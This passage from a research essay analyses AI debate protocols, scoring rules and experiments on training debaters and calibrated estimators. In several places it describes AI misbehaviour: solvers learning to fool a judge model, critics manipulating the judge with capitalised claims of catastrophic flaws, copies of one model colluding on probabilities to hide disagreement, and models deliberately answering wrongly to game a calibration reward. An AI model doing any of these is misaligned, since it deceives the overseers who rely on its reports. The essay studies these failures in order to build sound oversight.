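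A penalty for failing such a test does not deter ignorant forecasters either. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a contract that pays a forecaster in advance and imposes a larger penalty if the test rejects the forecasts. If the payment is 1, the penalty is 10 and the chance of rejection is 1%, an ignorant forecaster still expects to gain 0.9.

There are several ways around the impossibility result:

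- Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that requires a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible history instead of only the one that occurs. For any random strategy, there are sequences of outcomes on which the forecaster is certain to fail. But an ignorant forecaster can draw up a finite list of possible processes and almost certainly pass if any of them produces the data. A debater also could not write out its probabilities for every claim a debate might reach.
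- *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* restricts attention to theories in which the order of the outcomes doesn't matter. A test based only on forecasts and outcomes can then resist manipulation. Claims in a debate depend on one another in ways that may not fit this restriction.
- *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, and asks what a forecaster's willingness to accept it reveals. For example, a judge could pay 0.2 minus the Brier score. A forecaster who thinks every claim is 50% likely expects to lose 0.05 per claim and should refuse, while one who can honestly say 90% expects to gain 0.11. The judge needs to know roughly how hard the claims are to set the fee.

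The approach most relevant to debate compares two forecasters. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which checks the outcomes for each combination of the two forecasters' forecasts. Suppose that half of 100 claims are true, and an ignorant debater gives them all 50%. An informed debater gives 90% to 50 of them, of which 45 are true, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 are true. The ignorant debater is calibrated over all 100 claims, but it fails cross-calibration because it gave 50% to the claims that the informed debater put at 90%, and 90% of those are true.

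Feinberg and Stewart proved that when an informed rival is present, an ignorant forecaster can pass only in a topologically small set of cases. Rewarding each debater for how much its Brier or log score beats its opponent's has a similar effect, since the informed debater scores better on average. Both methods need one debater to know more than the other, so they do not help with an obfuscated argument in which neither debater can tell which step is false.

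Olszewski and Sandroni point out that these results are more encouraging for the forecaster, because they show that a forecaster can meet a demanding standard without knowing the truth. Prover-estimator debate depends on the related fact that its honest estimator only needs probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth.

### Collusion between copies of one model

Debaters can also exploit a scoring rule together. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three forecasters who put the chance of rain at 20%, 40% and 60%. Each receives $1 minus their Brier score. If all three report their average belief, 40%, instead of their own, their total pay rises by 8 cents whether or not it rains.

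| Reports | Total pay if it rains | Total pay if it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40% and 60% | $1.84 | $2.44 |
| 40%, 40% and 40% | $1.92 | $2.52 |

The Brier penalty depends on the square of the error, so moving the reports toward their average saves more on the worse forecast than it costs on the better one. If every forecaster reports the average, the total saving is the sum of the squared distances from it, or 0.2² + 0² + 0.2² = 0.08. The forecasters can divide the money saved so that each is better off. Freeman and colleagues cite a 2011 proof by Chun and Shachter that every strictly proper scoring rule allows this kind of collusion if it pays each forecaster separately.

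Suppose one debater believes a claim is 98% likely and the other believes it is 60% likely. If both say 79%, their combined Brier score improves by 0.072, and the judge does not find out that they disagree. This is especially harmful under the 2020 rules, which require the judge to assume at least one debater is honest and to accept any claim on which both agree. Barnes and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that what the judge does when both debaters lie doesn't affect the best strategy, but they had not worked out how it would affect training.

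Human forecasters who want to collude have to find each other and agree on how to split the money, but two copies of one model may not need to communicate, because each can predict what the other believes. A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues suggested that the debaters share a network's internal activations as well as its weights, so that each would know whatever the other knew. This would help an honest debater detect a lie, but it would also make it easier for the two to collude.

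With two debaters, the remedy is the rule that Barnes and Christiano already use, which gives each debater its own score minus the other's. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) note in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* that the total is then always zero, so the debaters cannot gain jointly. Prover-estimator debate is also zero-sum.

The problem is harder with three or more forecasters, such as a panel of estimators, because two of them can collude at the expense of the rest. Freeman and colleagues found a strictly proper rule that prevents this if forecasters can't report probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. But even with five forecasters and reports restricted to 10% to 90%, the largest payments could reach tens of trillions of dollars. Scaling them down leaves almost no reward for accuracy in ordinary cases. Another of their rules removes the gain from collusion by paying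 everyone the score of the median report, but a forecaster whose report cannot affect the median then has no reason to be accurate.

Neyman and Roughgarden solved the general problem with a rule that needs no such limits. With m forecasters, each receives

own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average report + α × the others' average probability for the actual outcome

where the score is a form of the Brier score in which higher is better, and α is a suitable constant. The last two terms do not depend on the forecaster's own report, so honesty remains the best strategy. The total reward of any group depends only on the average of its reports, and changing that average lowers the total for at least one outcome. A group therefore cannot guarantee itself a gain by misreporting.

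Under these rules, debaters gain nothing by colluding, but they also lose nothing as a group. If two debaters both say 90% for a claim they believe is 50% likely, each receives zero, the same as if both had been honest. Either could gain an average of 0.16 under the Brier score by switching to 50%, so the rules deter collusion when each debater pursues its own score. They fail if the debaters share another goal, such as getting the judge to accept a particular answer.

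### Penalties for inconsistent estimates

Coherence checks are supposed to catch dishonest debaters, but an opponent can use them against an honest one by choosing claims with an unexpected connection. Suppose that x is the product of two very large primes that neither debater can find. The opponent asks how likely the smaller prime is to leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Large primes leave remainders of 1 and 2 about equally often, so the honest debater says 50%. It says the same about the larger prime, and gives 25% to the claim that both leave a remainder of 1.

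The opponent then divides x by 3 and finds a remainder of 2. This happens only when exactly one of the primes leaves a remainder of 1, as with 35 = 5 × 7, so the claim that both do must be false. Under a rule that penalizes debaters for the size of a mismatch, the honest debater loses 0.25.

The honest debater could have avoided this with one division, but only if it had thought to do it. A thousand claims form almost 500,000 pairs, and checking a long list for coherence is NP-complete in general. The opponent needs only one mismatch, and it can write the claims with that mismatch in mind. A dishonest debater with a simple, consistent false story may be harder to catch in an inconsistency than an honest debater with a thousand reasonable estimates.

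Cross-examination can harm honest debaters in the same way. One reader of the post by Barnes and colleagues suggested that a debater should win outright if its opponent and a copy of that opponent answer a yes-or-no question differently. The reader then pointed out that even honest copies would disagree if the question were obscure enough. If each copy independently answers "yes" 80% of the time, the two disagree 32% of the time. Over ten such questions, they have a 98% chance of disagreeing at least once. Stated probabilities help because both copies can say 80%.

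In prover-estimator debate, the prover earns money from exactly this kind of mismatch. The soundness theorem protects an honest estimator, but only if it has enough computing power, which may be much more than the prover uses. Suppose instead that the estimator is too small, and that at each of three divisions the prover can detect a mismatch of just two percentage points and tell its direction. With ρ = 4, the prover gains

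0.02 × (1/64 + 1/16 + 1/4) ≈ 0.0066

on average, while the prize for a correct answer is only 1/256, or about 0.0039. If a wrong answer gives the prover more opportunities to confuse the estimator, the wrong answer may pay better. The estimator's blanket doubt can deny an honest prover its reward, and here the prover's confusing questions take a reward from an honest estimator.

A judge could let debaters correct their probabilities when an opponent demonstrates a connection, and penalize them only if they refuse. The honest debater in the example would change 25% to 0% and avoid the penalty. But a dishonest debater could state whatever probabilities suited its argument and correct them only when someone noticed.

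Another option is to ignore mismatches below a certain size, such as five percentage points. This protects honest debaters from minor oversights, but a dishonest debater could use the whole allowance at every level of a long argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) found more generally that accuracy checks with a tolerance leave debaters some freedom in what they report.

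## What experiments with language models show

The theorems prove that good strategies for prover-estimator debate exist, but not that ordinary training will find them. Guan and Hou ran what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol with trained language models. Their prover hardly changed during training, and their estimator did not reliably improve.

### A trial with small Llama models

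The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test whose passages are often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover divided this claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each subclaim a probability, and the prover chose one to divide further. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge. They checked the final claim several times, and the majority verdict counted.

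The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration to lower its Brier score. They updated the prover only in every fifth iteration, at most 20 times in total, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward.

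For comparison, Guan and Hou first ran debates on 300 questions without training. The estimator's Brier score varied widely between groups of debates. It sometimes reached zero, a perfect score, but only because the estimator had failed to state a valid probability. With training, the score mostly stayed within a narrower range but did not steadily improve. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend. This figure is hard to interpret because Guan and Hou do not report what share of the subclaims were true. If 60% were true, an estimator could reach 0.6 by calling every subclaim true.

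The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, so it was still choosing words with nearly the same probabilities as the original model. Guan and Hou say that an untrained prover would probably have behaved much the same.

Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Their Brier scores kept fluctuating, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to run 120 iterations. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5 at every level, even though it was given the passage.

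According to the abstract, the debaters converged to "degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses" or collapsed into uninformative behavior. The measurements fit collapse better, because the prover had barely changed from its starting point and so had not learned to exploit anything.

### Whether the failure was structural

Guan and Hou call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". They argue that the theory's assumptions failed together. Incoherent subclaims made the judge's verdicts noisy, so the estimator learned little from them, and its erratic probabilities gave the prover no clear way to increase its reward. In their view, the model's existing habits and the noise in training then overwhelmed the incentives the protocol was supposed to create.

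This may be right, but the trial doesn't rule out simpler explanations. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debate trees and a lack of supervision over the subclaims among its limitations. A structural failure should persist in capable models with enough training. The best evidence for a structural failure is that all three model sizes failed, but the largest was still small, and its 120 iterations included only 24 prover updates, one every five iterations. The training method also penalized the prover for moving away from the original model, so a flat KL divergence is not surprising.

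Guan and Hou may also have run too few debates. In the earlier example with three divisions, the extra reward for a more accurate prover equaled its standard error only after about 65,000 debates. At three debates per question, 100 iterations would reach that number only if each batch had more than 200 questions. The comparison is rough, because Guan and Hou used different rewards.

Those rewards were one of several departures from the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyzed:

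| | Protocol in the revised paper | Guan and Hou's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's statement | A joint distribution over the subclaims | A probability for each subclaim |
| Estimator's reward | The negative of the prover's reward | Its Brier score |
| Prover's reward | Weighted bets on whether each probability is too high or too low | A reward for finding badly estimated subclaims and reaching correct answers |

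The honest estimator defeats an obfuscated argument by stating that exactly one of ten subclaims is false. Separate probabilities for each subclaim cannot express this, so even a fully successful trial under these rules would not have tested that defense.

The estimator's training labels raise another problem. As Guan and Hou describe it, the verdict on the final claim also set the labels for the claims above it. But a true final claim does not make the claims above it true. In an obfuscated argument, nearly every possible final claim is true, so this method would train the estimator to treat the false claims that the argument supports as true.

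The trial provides very little evidence about obfuscation. Hiding a flaw requires an argument that otherwise holds together, and this prover struggled to write subclaims that were related to one another. Guan and Hou did not build a test with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation in any other way, and they say that their results do not refute the protocol. They also describe two comparison methods, direct answering and ordinary recursive debate, but report results for neither, so the trial cannot show whether stated probabilities made the debates better or worse. It does show that small models did not learn the game from this training, even when nobody was trying to mislead them.

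Guan and Hou propose fixing the parts one at a time. Researchers would first make sure the judge's verdicts were stable, then collect coherent subclaims and train the estimator on them until it was calibrated. Joint training would come later, and work on deep arguments with hidden flaws would come last.

The factoring example would suit that last test. An experimenter who multiplies two large primes knows which range contains a factor, even though neither debater can find it. Half of the debates could use the false argument that the product is prime, and the other half sound arguments of similar length. A successful estimator would reject the false conclusions and accept the sound ones. The sound arguments are needed because an estimator that rejected every long argument would pass a test that used only false ones.

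The kind of equilibrium may also affect how hard the game is to learn. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, so the estimator has to keep adapting as the prover changes. Li and colleagues designed their protocol so that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and they expect such games to be much more stable to train. Running both protocols with the same models would help show whether the kind of equilibrium was part of the problem.

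### How coherent language-model forecasts are

An estimator needs to give probabilities that are consistent with each other and match the facts. Researchers have tested these two abilities separately, usually by asking a single model for forecasts or answers outside any debate.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues asked models about logically related events, with a separate query for each. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and several sizes of Llama 3.1. One set of questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and another from news articles. All the events happened after the models' training data ended.

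Paleka and colleagues applied ten consistency checks and measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. The bets use the log score, so errors near certainty count for more. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, which the researchers set as the threshold for failing a check. If it gives 89% and 1% instead, the total is again off by ten percentage points, but the profit is about 0.057.

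The table gives the results for five of the checks. The correlations are across forecasters, and a positive number means that forecasters with larger violations also tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Check | o1-mini's failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini's failures, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
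| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A and B" lies within the bounds set by A and B | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The model passed the check on "A and B" more often than the other checks, but that check is easy to pass because the bounds on a conjunction are often wide. Accuracy was most closely related to results on the checks of conditional probabilities, which debaters need to express doubts that depend on each other.

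These models are now old, but the problem persists. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that incoherence is common and often sizable, and that it is worse when the events have many logical links, even for models that do well on simpler groups of events. This is a bad sign for debate, where a decomposition consists of linked claims. Coherence also varied strongly with how the researchers asked for the probabilities.

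*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) attributes much of the incoherence to asking a model about each event separately, which gives it no way to make its answers agree. Prover-estimator debate partly avoids this by requiring the estimator to give one joint distribution over all of a claim's subclaims, although the estimator can still contradict an earlier round.

### Whether coherence makes forecasts more accurate

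Paleka and colleagues and *Dutch Books for Language Models* both report that more coherent models tend to be more accurate. Measuring violations by the trader's profit, Paleka and colleagues found correlations across all ten checks of 0.62 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions. But they tested only a small group of forecasters and left out those that scored worse than always saying 50%. They also acknowledge that part of the correlation may arise because better models are better at both tasks. These results compare models, but a judge with two lists of probabilities needs to know whether the more coherent list is the more accurate one.

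Paleka and colleagues addressed that question more directly by repairing a model's forecasts. They replaced GPT-4o mini's answers to related questions with the prices the trader would choose. Repeating this made the forecasts more coherent on the check used for the repair, but it did not reliably improve them on other checks or make them more accurate.

An example helps explain how this can happen. Suppose a debater gives a claim 90% and its opposite 30%. The closest coherent pair is 80% and 20%. This repair lowers the total Brier penalty by 0.02 whether or not the claim is true. But if the claim is true, the penalty for the claim itself rises from 0.01 to 0.04. In that case, the repair improves the worse forecast but worsens the better one, which may be the one that matters to the debate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes this as "stealing" strength from related forecasts,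 and recommends looking at the evidence and reasoning behind each number before adjusting it.

A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass the checks on opposites and rewordings by always saying 50%. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate. They suggest training the model against an adversary that looks for checks the model will fail, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes such a method. The adversary would play much the same role as the prover in prover-estimator debate.

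Training for accuracy may be the more promising way to improve coherence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced the violations found by Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, although the training did not reward consistency. For debate, this favors scoring probabilities against verified outcomes wherever possible and using coherence as an additional check.

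### Training models to state their confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. Standard training for reasoning gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer. Their method subtracts the Brier score from this reward:

- Correct answer with stated confidence q: 1 − (1 − q)²
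- Wrong answer with stated confidence q: −q²

A model whose answer has probability p of being correct gets the highest average reward by stating p, as with any proper scoring rule. That average is p², so the model also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct earns 0.81 on average, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models trained on calibration alone may do this. Replacing the Brier score with the log score while keeping the point for correctness also fails, because a model with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.07 for an honest answer and 0 for a deliberately wrong one at 0% confidence. In a debate,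 a debater that chooses its own claims would have this incentive, but an estimator would not, because the prover chooses the claims.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. One version was trained on 20,000 questions based on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the necessary paragraphs were removed from many questions so that the model would sometimes have to be unsure. Another version was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares each version's accuracy and expected calibration error with those of a model rewarded only for correctness.

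| Training data and test | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, with Brier score | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same kind of question | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

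This is good evidence that a Brier reward works in training. It greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, in a model no larger than Guan and Hou's largest. The subclaims and their labels are therefore a more likely cause of a weak training signal in their trial than the Brier score.

Calibration remained much worse on unfamiliar questions, where stated confidence was off by 21 to 25 percentage points on average. A separate network that learned to predict whether another model's answers were correct had the same weakness, with a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other datasets. This network is the closest counterpart to an estimator, which also judges claims that another model wrote. A prover could deliberately look for unfamiliar kinds of claims.

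Even an error of 0.03 (3 percentage points) is large for a long argument. In the example with 1,024 leaves, the two debaters' probabilities for a leaf differed by only 0.09 percentage points. The 0.03 figure is an average over all confidence levels, so the error may be smaller near certainty, but Damani and colleagues did not test distinctions this fine.

Training with the Brier reward also made the model more coherent. Its confidences in mutually exclusive answers should add up to at most 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. They still exceeded 100% on unfamiliar datasets, but by less than without the Brier reward.

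Later work changes what the model states or what it learns from:

- *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model states during its reasoning. This is closer to what debate needs, because errors in an argument arise at particular steps.
- *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares the Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.
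- *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on Damani and colleagues' reward to train models to reason about distributions over answers.

All of this training uses questions with known answers and involves no opponent. In a debate, an estimator has to stay calibrated on claims that a prover has selected in order to expose the estimator's errors.

### Debate training without stated probabilities

Larger experiments have had more success with a simpler kind of debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics. The same model wrote a solution as the solver and, as the critic, argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was correct. If six votes favored the solver, the solver received 0.75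 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures.

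This weakens Guan and Hou's broader conclusion that the incentives in debate do not carry over to trained models. The experiment supports debate training in general but doesn't test the proposed defense against obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues' debaters stated no probabilities, and the reward of 0.75 was only a share of the judge's votes. The judge could also read the solver's whole solution, so there were no unexplored branches that could contain a hidden error.

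The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that the critic wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In early runs with no word limit, the critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

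In 2026, another team ran a similar experiment, also without stated probabilities, using a Qwen model of 30 billion parameters and easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They think their own results differed partly because the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and so had less to learn.

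How well debate works also depends on the judge's ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer. Debate gave better results only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found a difference between judges. Its debaters had to defend an assigned statement for three rounds and could not concede. Under that rule, a debater assigned a false statement would be unable to give an honest probability, since that would mean admitting the statement was probably false.

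Stated probabilities might not have stopped the critics from manipulating the judge. Suppose a critic estimates that a solution is 95% likely to be correct but can persuade the judge to reject it. If the critic's stated probability is scored against the judge's verdict, the critic gets the best score by stating a low probability and then persuading the judge to reject the solution.
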